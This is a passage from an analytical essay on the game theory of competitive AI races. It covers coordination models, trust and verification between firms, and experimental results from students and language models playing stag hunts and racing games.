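m = 2 − Φ(1.86(y − m))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and 1.86 comes from the sizes of the two errors. If the regulator publishes 1.7, m is about 1.15. If it publishes 1.3, m is about 1.85. The published figure is the less accurate of the two sources about the fine, but it is the better guide to what the rival expects.

An announcement that understates enforcement can therefore do harm. If the true fine is 1.6 and both firms privately estimate it correctly, they would show restraint without an announcement. If the regulator publishes 1.3, their best estimate falls only to 1.54, but the boundary rises to 1.85, so they race.

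Publishing a more precise figure brings the selection problem back. With private errors of 0.1, the firms can again have several equilibria once the typical error of the published figure falls below about 0.17. If that error falls to 0.1 and the published figure is 1.5, the firms could settle into almost always restraining or almost always racing. Hellwig (2002) shows more generally, in *Public information, private information, and the multiplicity of equilibria in coordination games*, that as both kinds of information become exact, all the equilibria of the game with common knowledge return if the public error shrinks fast enough relative to the private one. This can happen even if the public information always remains less accurate than the private information.

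Markets can supply the public figure without a regulator. In Angeletos and Werning's *Crises and Prices*, investors trade an asset using private information, and its price reveals some of that information to everyone. Several equilibria then always exist when the noise is small. If insurers published what they charge firms that have dropped human review, those premiums might give the accounting firms a similar public figure.

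Publishing a fine of exactly 1.3 is still better for restraint than publishing a vague one, because it makes restraint possible again, though not certain. If a regulator publishes only when its enforcement is strong, firms may treat its silence as a sign of weak enforcement.

### A test with students

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, compared public and private information in the laboratory. Their game models an attack on a currency, which is profitable only if enough traders join. Players prefer the joint attack, so it corresponds to joint restraint in the delegation race, and staying out corresponds to racing.

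They ran 29 sessions in Frankfurt and Barcelona, each with 15 students. In most sessions, students played 16 rounds of ten decisions each. The safe option paid 20 points in one half of the session and 50 in the other. The risky option paid Y points if enough people chose it and nothing otherwise. Y was drawn at random between 10 and 90, and the higher it was, the fewer people had to choose the risky option for it to pay. In the public sessions everyone saw Y, while in the private ones each student saw a separate number within 10 points of it.

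Theory predicts that players switch to the risky option once Y, or their estimate of it, passes some threshold. *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001), an earlier account of the experiment, reports that 92% of choices by first-time participants fitted such a rule. The next table shows the average thresholds in the main sessions, taken from Heinemann's lecture *Speculative Attacks and the Theory of Global Games*. The group would earn most by switching as soon as Y exceeds the safe payoff.

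| | Safe payoff 20 | Safe payoff 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted with public information, if players choose as in a global game with tiny errors | 44.0 | 64.0 |
| Observed with public information | 37.6 | 53.2 |
| Predicted with private information | 41.8 | 66.0 |
| Observed with private information | 41.8 | 57.0 |

When the researchers changed the payoffs, thresholds moved in the direction the theory predicts. But people took the risk at lower thresholds than predicted in three of the four cases, and public information made them bolder, lowering the average threshold by 3.6 points. If groups were free to settle on any equilibrium, public information should also have made the outcome harder to predict, but it did not. Behaviour in the public sessions was consistent with each player expecting any other to take the risk with a probability of about 2/3, which is more optimistic than even odds.

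Two longer sessions with private information and a safe payoff of 50 ran for 40 rounds, which should have given the contagion argument time to work. Their thresholds averaged 60 and 56, below the predicted 66. Heinemann explains that everyone profits when all players deviate downward from the prediction. People also rarely carry out the whole argument. Heinemann and colleagues cite experiments in which players did not get beyond about three levels of reasoning about one another's beliefs. In the example with the fine, three rounds of that reasoning leave the choice undetermined anywhere between 1.245 and 1.755.

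A fine somewhat below 1.5 might therefore be enough in practice, especially if the regulator publishes it. The experiment supports this only loosely, because its groups never coordinated on any outcome requiring more than 12 of the 15 players, while coordination between two competing firms requires both. Heinemann and colleagues also report an earlier experiment, by Antonio Cabrales, Rosemarie Nagel and Roc Armenter, in which players reached the risk-dominant equilibrium under both public and private information. In that game the risk-dominant action also had the best guaranteed payoff, as racing does for the accounting firms under any fine below 2.

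## How much trust and monitoring does stopping require?

So far, both accounting firms have been willing to restrain if they expected their rival to do the same, and have been unsure only about the rival's choice and the size of the fine. But a firm may also be unsure whether its rival is a committed racer, which would race whatever anyone else did, perhaps because it expects to escape the fine or because its investors care only about growth. Even a small chance of facing a committed racer can matter, since a firm that restrains against one gets the worst payoff, S. How much it matters depends partly on how quickly each firm can see what the other is doing.

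### The security dilemma

Scholars of international relations know this problem from arms races. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) uses the stag hunt to explain why a hunter may fear that another will defect, even though both would most like to catch the stag together. The other hunter might misunderstand the situation, fail to resist chasing a passing rabbit, or distrust a third member of the group. Voicing this suspicion makes things worse, because the others then expect the person who voiced it to defect.

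States also face the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but a navy that large also threatened every country with a coast, trade or colonies. Delegation can create a similar problem. A defence ministry might build a system that can launch strikes without human approval, intending to switch it on only if its enemy switches on a similar system first. The enemy would see the system without knowing how the ministry intended to use it.

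In Jervis's view, the harm a state suffers when it is exploited (the payoff S) drives the dilemma most strongly. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does, so the two sides choose in turn instead of at the same time.

In the model in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024), each player is either normal, with the payoffs of a stag hunt, or bad, and a bad player always takes the hostile action. The model depends only on payoffs and beliefs, so it applies to both delegation and development. In a race, a bad player is a firm committed to racing. With a fine of 1.2 on every firm that races (T = 3.8, R = 4, P = 0.8, S = 0), a normal firm will restrain only if it is at least 80% sure that its rival will too. If the firms choose at the same time, joint restraint is an equilibrium only if each puts the chance that its rival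 is a committed racer at 20% or less. Mistrust on one side is enough to prevent joint restraint. If B thinks A is 30% likely to be a committed racer, B will race, and A, expecting this, will race too, even if it knows that B is normal. Joint racing remains an equilibrium however much the firms trust each other.

Now suppose A chooses first, in public, and cannot change its mind before B responds. If A races, B races too and A gets 0.8. If A restrains, a normal B also restrains and A gets 4, while a committed racer leaves A with 0. With x as the chance that B is a committed racer, A does better to restrain if

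4(1 − x) > 0.8

which holds whenever x is below 80%. Joint racing between normal firms is then no longer an equilibrium, because B can see what A has done and doesn't have to guess. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also allow for misperception. If B mistakes A's restraint for racing one time in ten, and races whenever it does, the limit on x falls only from 80% to 78%.

### How a few committed racers can make everyone race

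In that model, restraint is still possible when both firms choose at the same time and each has a 5% chance of being a committed racer. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows that a 5% chance can make racing certain if the other players differ in how reluctant they are to race.

In their model, two states decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Building costs a state c, which may include political or moral costs, and only the state itself knows its c. A state that builds alone gains m, and a state that holds back while its rival builds loses d. The payoffs are

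- T = m − c
- R = 0
- P = −c
- S = −d

The two states' costs are independent and always below d, so each state wants to build if it is sure its rival will. A state with c below m is a committed racer. Any other state builds only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to build. If q is that probability, it builds when

c < (1 − q)m + qd

Suppose m = 0.4, d = 10, and costs are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 8. Each state then has a 5% chance of being a committed racer. Because its rival will build with a probability of at least 5%, a state does better by building if its cost is below 0.88, and there is an 11% chance that its cost is that low. Repeating this step raises the chance of building to 18%, 27%, 37%, 50%, 65%, 82% and then 100%. Both states build in the only equilibrium, even though each had a 95% chance of being a state that would most prefer that neither build.

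Baliga and Sjöström call the requirement for this the multiplier condition. It holds if F(c) × d is at least c for every possible cost c, where F(c) is the probability that a state's cost is at most c. It fails when fairly low costs are rare. Suppose 5% of possible states still have costs below 0.4, but the others have costs between 4 and 6. No state has a cost between 0.4 and 0.88, so the spread stops at 5% and the rest can restrain. Most of the damage in the first example therefore comes from borderline states, which would restrain if they were slightly less worried.

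This contagion differs from the one in Carlsson and van Damme's global games, where players receive closely related estimates of the same payoffs and choose the risk-dominant action. Here the states' costs are unrelated, and the contagion requires large uncertainty about them. Risk dominance does not affect the outcome. In the first example, two states with costs of 6 both build, even though restraint is the risk-dominant action in the game between them.

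For the accounting firms, c could be the legal exposure from dropping review, or the objections of the firm's own engineers. The contagion works only if mistrust is mutual. If everyone knew that firm A's c was 6, A would only have to worry about the 5% chance that B was a committed racer, so A would restrain. B would then restrain too, unless it was a committed racer. So one firm credibly disclosing its own c can be enough to make restraint possible. Baliga and Sjöström also find that messages with no direct effect on payoffs can nearly eliminate arming when committed racers are very rare.

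### Gestures a racer would not make

A firm can also try to show by its conduct that it is not a committed racer, but this is informative only if a firm that intends to race would not find the same conduct worthwhile. A contract that pays customers heavily for any unreviewed change is therefore more informative than a promise to keep human review, because a future racer would lose a lot of money under the contract but lose nothing by making the promise.

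Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, finds that costly signals can reassure if trustworthy players are more willing than others to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out a two-round version of the model from Kydd's later work and test it. The payoffs are

| | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
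| Trustworthy player | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Untrustworthy player | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

In a single round, an untrustworthy player always does better by racing. Each player knows its own type and believes the other is trustworthy with probability t. First-round payoffs are multiplied by a number z, which sets the stakes of that round.

Suppose trustworthy players restrain in the first round, untrustworthy ones race, and a trustworthy player restrains again in the second round only if both restrained in the first. For either type, first-round restraint then brings a chance t of getting 2 in the second round. A trustworthy player would get it from joint restraint and an untrustworthy one by cheating. The gesture is therefore worth 2t to both types, but its cost differs. An untrustworthy player gives up z by restraining, whatever its rival does. A trustworthy player gains z if its rival also restrains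 and loses z if it doesn't, for an average cost of z(1 − 2t). The gesture separates the two types if

z(1 − 2t) ≤ 2t ≤ z

With t = 1/3, the second-round prize is worth 0.67. At z = 1, a trustworthy player loses 0.33 by restraining and an untrustworthy one loses 1, so only the trustworthy player restrains. At z = 0.5, an untrustworthy player would lose little enough to restrain too, and at z = 3, restraint is too risky for either. At every positive level of trust, there is some z at which only the trustworthy player restrains, but the range narrows quickly as trust falls, from 0.67–2 when t is 1/3 to 0.20–0.25 when t is 10%.

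Jervis recommends breaking a large deal into small steps, so that each side can check the other's conduct and loses little if the other cheats. Kydd's model supports this, but it also implies that the first step can be too small. If an accounting firm lets its rival audit the review of routine updates but not of changes to payment systems, the rival learns little about the firm's intentions, because a firm that planned to race on payment systems could allow the same audit at little risk.

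The gesture also does not remove the racing equilibrium. Yoder and Haynes note that racing in both rounds is an equilibrium for all values of t and z. Like Kydd, they set it aside, arguing that players who trust each other enough would not choose it.

Their experiment suggests that trust is harder to build than the model implies. At Purdue University, 321 participants, mostly students, played for money in random pairs, with t set at 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3. As the model predicts, trustworthy pairs cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate. But even when t was 2/3, they both cooperated at most 54% of the time. When t was 1/3, they failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time even at intermediate stakes. Excessive pessimism seems to explain part of this. Some trustworthy players raced in situations where they would have earned more on average by restraining first.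 They raised their trust less after seeing the other player cooperate than those who restrained did, and they guessed the other player's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who restrained.

### Stopping for good

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models the development race with both doubt about the rival and slow detection. Unlike in their *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm that stops cannot restart, and its rival may not notice for some time that it has stopped.

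Two firms start level, and each advances at a steady speed until it stops. The main example uses the profit formula from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, in which a firm's own progress makes its profits grow at rate α and its rival's progress makes them shrink at rate β. While at least one firm is advancing, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits strikes at rate λ. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from the technology they have. The firms discount future profits at rate r.

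Suppose first that each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and that λ is greater than α. A firm whose rival has stopped then has more to lose from the danger than to gain from further progress, so it stops too. Either firm can therefore end the race by stopping. Both know this, so both stop at once in every equilibrium. As in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model in which players take turns, visible moves remove the racing equilibrium.

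If the benefit of progress outweighs the danger at first, the firms race for a while. Fudenberg and Koh show that they go at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than a firm tied with its rival would go if the rival's capability were frozen. In one of their examples, in which better technology cuts production costs, these limits are 0.51 and 0.59, so competition takes the technology only a little further than a monopolist would.

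The main example uses r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. If one unit of time is a year, the values below are multiples of a firm's current annual profit.

| Outcome | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop now | 1/r | 10 |
| Both race until the disaster | 1/(r + λ − α + β) | 1.18 |
| A firm stops and its rival never does | 1/(r + λ + β) | 0.74 |

(Fudenberg and Koh also state a condition that r exceed α − β, which these numbers do not meet, but all three values are finite without it.)

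Joint stopping is worth more than eight times as much as joint racing, because a danger of 1 per year makes a disaster 63% likely within the first year. A player who stops against a rival that never stops loses only another 0.44.

Next, suppose that when one firm stops, its rival notices only after a random delay that averages 1/ω, where ω is the detection rate. Until then, the firm that stopped loses ground and remains exposed to the danger. If both firms are certain to be rational, racing forever is an equilibrium only when ω is below rα/(λ − α + β), which is 0.067 here, that is, when the average delay exceeds 15 years. With faster detection, every equilibrium ends in stopping, though the firms may race for a time because each would like the other to stop first.

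### Three levels of trust

Fudenberg and Koh then allow that a rival may be a committed racer, which they call a crazy type. They assume each firm is rational with probability p and measure trust by the odds p/(1 − p), so odds of 1 mean a 50% chance that a firm is rational.

A rational firm could stop first and hope that its rival notices and follows, or both firms could stop on an agreed date without waiting for proof. Stopping first is worthwhile only if the rival is likely enough to be rational and learns of the stop quickly enough. Stopping together avoids the delay before the rival follows, but it tempts each firm to keep racing past the agreed date until it has confirmed that the other stopped.

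At a detection rate of 0.5, for an average delay of two years, their formulas give three zones:

| Chance that the rival is rational | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | Both firms race until the disaster in every equilibrium |
| 8.7% to 17.4% | Rational firms stopping at once is an equilibrium, and so is racing forever |
| Above 17.4% | Stopping at once is an equilibrium, and racing forever is unlikely between rational firms |

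In the middle zone, each firm is willing to stop if the other stops at the same time, but neither is willing to go first. This is the problem of equilibrium selection. At higher levels of trust, a firm would go first if it thought its rival was likely to hold out forever, which limits the probability that two rational firms both race forever. To find the upper limit, divide the odds that a firm is rational at the zone's upper boundary by the actual odds, then square the result. If each firm is 50% likely to be rational, the limit is 4.4%.

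The requirement is only 8.7% because, under the assumed numbers, a firm that stops risks losing 0.44 for a chance to get close to 10. If the danger is 0.6 per year instead of 1, which is still more than the gain from progress, racing is worth 2.22 and stopping alone against a committed racer is worth 1.05. The middle zone then disappears, and both firms race in every equilibrium unless the chance that a rival is rational is at least 38%. Firms that think the technology is less dangerous need more trust before they stop, even if they agree that stopping together would be best.

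### When faster news makes stopping harder

Better monitoring helps a firm that stops first, because its rival follows sooner. But it also reduces what a firm loses by continuing to race while it waits for proof, which undermines an agreement to stop together. The next table gives the average value of each option at three detection rates, assuming the odds that the rival is rational are 0.09, a probability of about 8.3%.

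| Detection rate | Average delay | Stop together | Race until the rival's stop is confirmed | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.3 years | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

A player who stops together with its rival or waits for confirmation assumes that a rational rival stops now, while a player who stops first assumes that a rational rival races until it learns of the stop.

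When a firm needs 3.3 years to learn that its rival has stopped, waiting for proof is too dangerous. A firm that expects a rational rival to stop does better to stop too, so joint stopping is an equilibrium. When the delay is one year, each firm prefers to wait for proof. But if both wait, neither gets it, and stopping first is still worse than racing, so both race until the disaster. When the delay is six months, stopping first is slightly better than racing forever, and a rational rival will follow.

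Joint stopping breaks down when the detection rate rises to about 0.43 per year, an average delay of 2.3 years. Stopping becomes possible again at about 1.79 per year, a delay of under seven months, but now one firm stops first and the other follows once it learns of this. A verification scheme would therefore be harmful here if it cut the delay from three years to one, but would help if it cut the delay to six months.

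This warning about partial transparency is narrow, because with these numbers the reversal happens only if each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at between about 7% and 12%. At higher levels of trust, faster detection moves the firms directly from the middle zone to the one where racing forever is unlikely.

### Can a rival see whether a firm has kept its reviewers?

Some of the model's assumptions fit delegation badly, including the assumption that stopping is permanent. An accounting firm that restores human review can drop it again next month, so its rival cannot treat the decision as final. Fudenberg and Koh point out that their limit on how far firms race no longer applies if firms can resume racing, because each can then threaten to do so. Such threats can help firms stop earlier, but they can also keep a race going.

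Some of the danger may also remain after firms stop, because bringing back reviewers may not remove the errors that unreviewed agents have already left in a system. Fudenberg and Koh consider a version in which all of the danger persists after both firms stop. Whether the race stops then depends on how fast the danger is growing, so a severe but constant danger does not stop it. Raising the danger by the same amount at every stage even prolongs the race, because firms that already face a severe risk have less future profit to protect. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect.

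The largest difference is probably what a rival can observe. Katzke and Futerman's hopes for a treaty depend on other states being able to see data centres, whereas a firm may be able to drop an approval step just by changing its settings. A firm can also keep the step but give its reviewers so little time that they approve everything, and then even its own managers may not know how much review is left. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that misperception is more likely where actions are harder to observe, as in covert or cyber operations, and internal delegation has the same problem.

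Their model covers only one kind of mistake, in which restraint looks like racing. A fast-moving firm with good reviewers might be mistaken for a racer. With delegation, the opposite mistake, in which racing looks like restraint, is probably more common, and it does more damage. In the earlier example, two firms choose in turn under a fine of 1.2. If a committed racer can pass for a firm that restrains, B should match A's apparent restraint only if it is still 80% sure that the restraint is real.

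| Chance that a committed racer passes for a restrainer | Highest prior chance that A is a committed racer at which B should restrain |
|---|---|
| 0% | Any |
| 10% | 71% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 20% |

If B can never tell whether the first player has stopped, choosing second gives B no advantage, and it needs as much trust as it would if both chose at the same time.

An outsider may learn little from job advertisements or the speed of a firm's releases, but an auditor with access to internal records could learn much more. Software that manages code changes can record who approved each one and how long the review took, and an auditor could insert test errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Delegation may therefore be harder than a training run to monitor from outside, but fairly easy to monitor from inside. It would still be difficult to prove that a firm has kept review everywhere,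 because an audit of one product is weak evidence about the others. In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, the news that a rival has stopped is conclusive.

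## What do people and language models choose?

In the standard example, joint restraint becomes an equilibrium once the fine on every racing firm exceeds 1, but it is risk dominant only above 1.5. A fine of 1.1 should be enough if people restrain whenever joint restraint is an equilibrium, but probably not if the danger of restraining alone deters them. Economists have tested this since the early 1990s by having students play stag hunts for money. The games usually have neutral labels and don't mention AI, so the results apply equally to delegation and development, as far as they apply to either. None of these experiments let players talk before choosing.

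### Stag hunts with the same critical belief

Early stag hunt experiments produced conflicting results. According to *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020), an overwhelming share of players chose to race in the first experiment, published in 1992, but players in another, from 2003, chose restraint more often than not.

Dal Bó and colleagues pooled eight experiments with 970 participants, who changed partners between rounds. In the two games where restraint was risk dominant, 96% and 100% of players restrained in the eighth round. Where racing was risk dominant, the share ranged from 0% to 90% across games. When the critical belief (p*) was 10 percentage points lower, the share who restrained was about 18 points higher. After controlling for p*, the researchers found no clear effect of which equilibrium was risk dominant.

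In *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*, Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck (2001) tested whether anything besides p* matters. They used three games in which p* was 80% but players lost different amounts by making mistakes. In each game, 64 people played 75 rounds in groups of eight, with random partners. The table shows their games (the first, second and fifth rows) and two others with the same p*, using the data that Dal Bó and colleagues collected. It gives both losses as multiples of R − P, the difference between the payoffs at the two equilibria, so that games with different units are comparable.

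| Loss from racing when the other restrains | Loss from restraining when the other races | Restrained in round 1 | Restrained in round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.36 | 75% | 71% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 70% | 55% |
| 0.375 | 1.5 | 72% | 55% |
| 1 | 4 | 41% | 13% |
| 2 | 8 | 53% | 31% |

(The first row also includes players from a later experiment.)

People restrained much less in the rows where mistakes were expensive, a difference that p* doesn't explain. Groups playing the same game also diverged. By the eighth round of the game in the second row, one group of eight had one member who restrained and another had seven.

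*Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* gives a different explanation for the effect of the payoffs. The games used by Battalio and colleagues also differ in how widely the payoffs from racing vary compared with those from restraint. When its experiment changed only this ratio, making restraint relatively riskier, people chose restraint much less often. Increasing the payoff lost through mistakes while holding the ratio fixed did not change how often they chose it.

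Either explanation could matter to a regulator choosing between devices. In the standard example, p* is 80% with any of three devices: a fine of 1.2 on every racer, a bonus of 1.5 for joint restraint, or a penalty of 1.5 on a lone racer. Measured as in the table, the loss from restraining alone is 0.25 under the fine, 0.57 under the bonus and 1 under the penalty. The ratio of payoff ranges ranks the three devices in the same order. If firms behave like these students, the fine should produce the most restraint, even though all three devices require the same confidence in the rival.

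People also seem to show more restraint when they can expect to meet the same person more often, as Dal Bó and colleagues find among the games with a p* of 80%. In a group of eight that plays 75 rounds, each pair meets about 11 times, while in the experiments behind the fourth row, pairs met at most twice. Competing firms usually deal with the same few rivals for years, so the higher figures are probably a better guide to how firms would behave.

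### Sixteen games on one screen

Most of the older experiments used games with a p* between 67% and 80%, so Dal Bó and colleagues ran a new one covering a wider range. Seventy students at Brown University played 15 rounds, each with a new partner. In every round, they made a choice in each of 16 stag hunts shown on the same screen. R was always 90 and P always 60, while T and S varied. At the end, the computer picked one game from one round, and students received $35 per 100 points they had earned in it.

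The next table shows the share of students who restrained in the last round, with p* in brackets.

| | S = 40 | S = 30 | S = 20 | S = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T = 25** | 97% (24%) | 96% (32%) | 91% (38%) | 57% (43%) |
| **T = 45** | 96% (31%) | 80% (40%) | 40% (47%) | 19% (53%) |
| **T = 65** | 84% (44%) | 36% (55%) | 20% (62%) | 10% (67%) |
| **T = 85** | 50% (80%) | 21% (86%) | 11% (89%) | 9% (91%) |

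Joint restraint is an equilibrium in all 16 games, yet in some of them hardly anyone restrained. Risk dominance is a much better rough guide to behavior. A majority restrained in seven of the eight games where restraint was risk dominant and in none of the other eight. This pattern took time to develop. In the first round, a majority restrained in 11 of the 16 games.

But p* does not fully explain the differences. In two games with almost the same p*, 84% restrained when T was 65 and S was 40, compared with 57% when T was 25 and S was 10. Half restrained in the game with a p* of 80%, where a lone restrainer still received 40 points. As in the older experiments, people seem to restrain more when they lose less by restraining alone, even if p* stays the same. Chance events within a group also affect restraint. In the game with a p* of 43%, it rose above 90% in one session and fell below 20%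 in another.

Dislike of risk does not explain the results. Another 70 students played the same games for points that served as percentage chances of winning $35. This method is meant to make people care only about their average number of points, and their choices were almost identical to the first group's.

In a game with a p* of 62%, restraint rose to a high level with experience among students who played only that game, but fell to 20% among those who played all 16. Dal Bó and colleagues suspected that 16 games were harder to think about, but adding three more actions to the single game did not reproduce the difference. They did find a spillover between games in the first round, when people showed more restraint in a game if the neighbouring games on the screen had a low p*.

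Delegation may resemble the version with 16 games. The accounting firms must make separate decisions about review for routine edits, payment systems and customer data, often with the same rival in mind. If the same spillover occurs here, firms that get used to racing on routine edits could be less likely to show restraint on payment systems, even when the payoffs there favour restraint.

Playing varied games can also help people reach the better equilibrium. In *Strategic similarity and emergent conventions*, Van Huyck, Battalio and Rankin (2000) had people play a series of similar stag hunts. Cooper and Van Huyck (2017) replicated the main result, that play converges to the payoff-dominant equilibrium when a convention emerges in a group. This is more encouraging than what Battalio and colleagues found with a single game repeated 75 times. This may be because a convention for many different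 games has to be a general rule, and "choose what is best for both" is easy to recognise. Firms whose products and tools keep changing may be in a similar position, but the result applies only to groups that develop a convention.

### Repeated and converted dilemmas

Results from repeated prisoner's dilemmas resemble those from the 16 games. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled experiments from fifteen articles and measured how often people cooperated in the first round. For each game, they calculated p* for the choice between always defecting and the trigger strategy. According to a summary by Dal Bó and colleagues, cooperation is rare and p* has little effect when the trigger strategy is not risk dominant. When it is risk dominant, cooperation increases as p* falls.

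In the standard example, restraint is risk dominant only at discount factors above 0.6, so this pattern suggests that raising the discount factor from 0.35 to 0.55 would achieve little. Raising it from 0.65 to 0.9 could achieve a lot, because p* would fall from 42% to 11%.

Players can also turn a one-off prisoner's dilemma into a different game themselves by promising each other payments. In an experiment by Charness and colleagues, such promises made cooperation much more common but far from universal. A player's offer may reveal something about that player, which a payment set by a regulator does not, so the same payoffs might produce less restraint if someone else imposed them.

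### People in an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied the choice in a development race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online, and 340 completed the experiment. Each played a company in a single race against one other participant. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. After each round they saw what the other had done. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

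The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. But a company that won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The losing company didn't face this risk, so the experiment models a company harmed by its own product rather than a shared catastrophe.

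A single round of this race has payoffs T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. Racing is dominant, and both players get more if both race than if both restrain. Game theorists call this a deadlock, which is neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt. Any dilemma comes from the risk that builds up over the whole race. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate the average total payoff for players who either always restrain or always race, and these totals give the values of p* in the next table.

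| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Type of game | p* | Unsafe choices after round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | None | 64% |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 68% | 56% |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 3% | 56% |

The clearest failure of p* in any of these experiments is between the two higher risk levels, where p* falls from 68% to 3% but people raced equally often.

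Part of the reason may be that the table allows only two strategies. Always restraining stops being an equilibrium once players can race once and then restrain, because doing so beats a constant restrainer by half a step with little risk. But allowing more strategies does not correct the prediction at 90% risk. When Fernández Domingos and Han add two strategies that copy the rival's last move, the only equilibrium at that risk level is to restrain first and copy from then on, and two players who did this would never race.

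Inexperience is probably a better explanation. In the stag hunts, p* predicted choices better after several rounds of practice. These participants ran only one race and had to judge a risk that depended on their combined choices. Firms may also have only one chance to learn from a race to develop powerful AI, but they make delegation decisions far more often, so they have more opportunity to learn the downsides of racing.

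Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would race less at 90% than at 60%, and that their attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In later exploratory analysis, the best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. If the rival had just raced, the odds that a player would race were about 2.3 times as high. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that this association doesn't establish that the rival's move caused the player's, because each move depends on everything that came before it.

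The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players showed restraint, players who were further behind were more likely to race, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two full models. When a player had just raced, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. The results therefore give more support to the idea that people match a rival's racing than to the idea that being behind makes them race.

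### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same race. In the first five rounds, people made the unsafe choice 56% of the time. The models' averages ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

GPT-5.4-nano came closest to people, at 54%, but played differently. The rival's previous move was by far the best predictor of people's choices, whereas no single factor predicted this model's choices well. Among the other models, GPT-5-nano's choices depended most on the gap between the two companies, those of two Gemini models on the level of risk, and Claude Sonnet 5's on the rival's last move. People also varied much more than the copies of any one model. Almost all of GPT-5-nano's games fit a single cautious pattern, which fit only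 39% of people.

Some models may not understand the game well enough for their choices to be strategic. Pham and colleagues tested this most thoroughly with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model. It was correct 97% of the time when recalling the rules, but only 22% when updating the state of the race and 17% when calculating expected payoffs. The much larger models in the comparison may do better.

Qwen's choices also depended on wording that should have made no difference. Pham and colleagues replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and presented the same game through different stories. Six of the stories changed the model's choices when P meant safe, in one case by 34 percentage points, but none did when Q meant safe. Pham and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which reversing the order of the action labels changed models' choices in stag hunts and prisoner's dilemmas.

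Instructions can have an even larger effect. In races with three to five companies, when GPT-5-nano was in the lead, it made the unsafe choice 6% of the time if the prompt described a cautious executive and 63% of the time if the description came from the risk-seeking end of the scale. A measured rate of racing therefore depends on both the model and its prompt.

### Stag hunts told as safety scenarios

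*GT-HarmBench* has the most extensive results on language models in stag hunts. It includes 317 stag hunt scenarios, which a language model wrote based on a catalogue of AI risks. Each scenario describes a situation and two options in words, usually without numerical payoffs. Each of fifteen models played against a copy of itself. On average, the models chose the cooperative option 57% of the time, with rates from 20% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 85% for Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3 8B.

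In the benchmark's prisoner's dilemmas, the average was 47%. Someone who believed that models simply follow their incentives would expect a bigger difference. The average also hides opposite patterns:

| Model | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas | Cooperation in stag hunts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% |

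Five of the 15 models cooperated less in stag hunts than in prisoner's dilemmas. The two sets contain different scenarios, so this result doesn't show that turning a given dilemma into a stag hunt would make those models race more. A cleaner test would change only T within the same scenario. The benchmark also doesn't vary p* systematically, so it can't show whether models respond to changes in p*.

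Presentation had a large effect here too. When the researchers added numerical payoffs to the stories, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken scenarios fell by about 11 points on average. When they presented only the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemmas, without the stories, models defected about 91% of the time. Much of the cooperation in the original scenarios therefore seems to come from the description of what is at stake.

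*GT-HarmBench* also tests remedies by describing them in the prompt. Across all the types of game, a trusted mediator who privately recommends an action to each player raised the rate of the best joint outcome by 31 percentage points, while binding contracts raised it by only 3. In the chicken scenarios, contracts raised the share of games ending in a crash from 6% to 38%, as models that were told the other side would give way often pressed ahead. These figures measure how models respond to a description of a remedy, and contracts might work differently if they were enforced.

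### From students and prompts to firms

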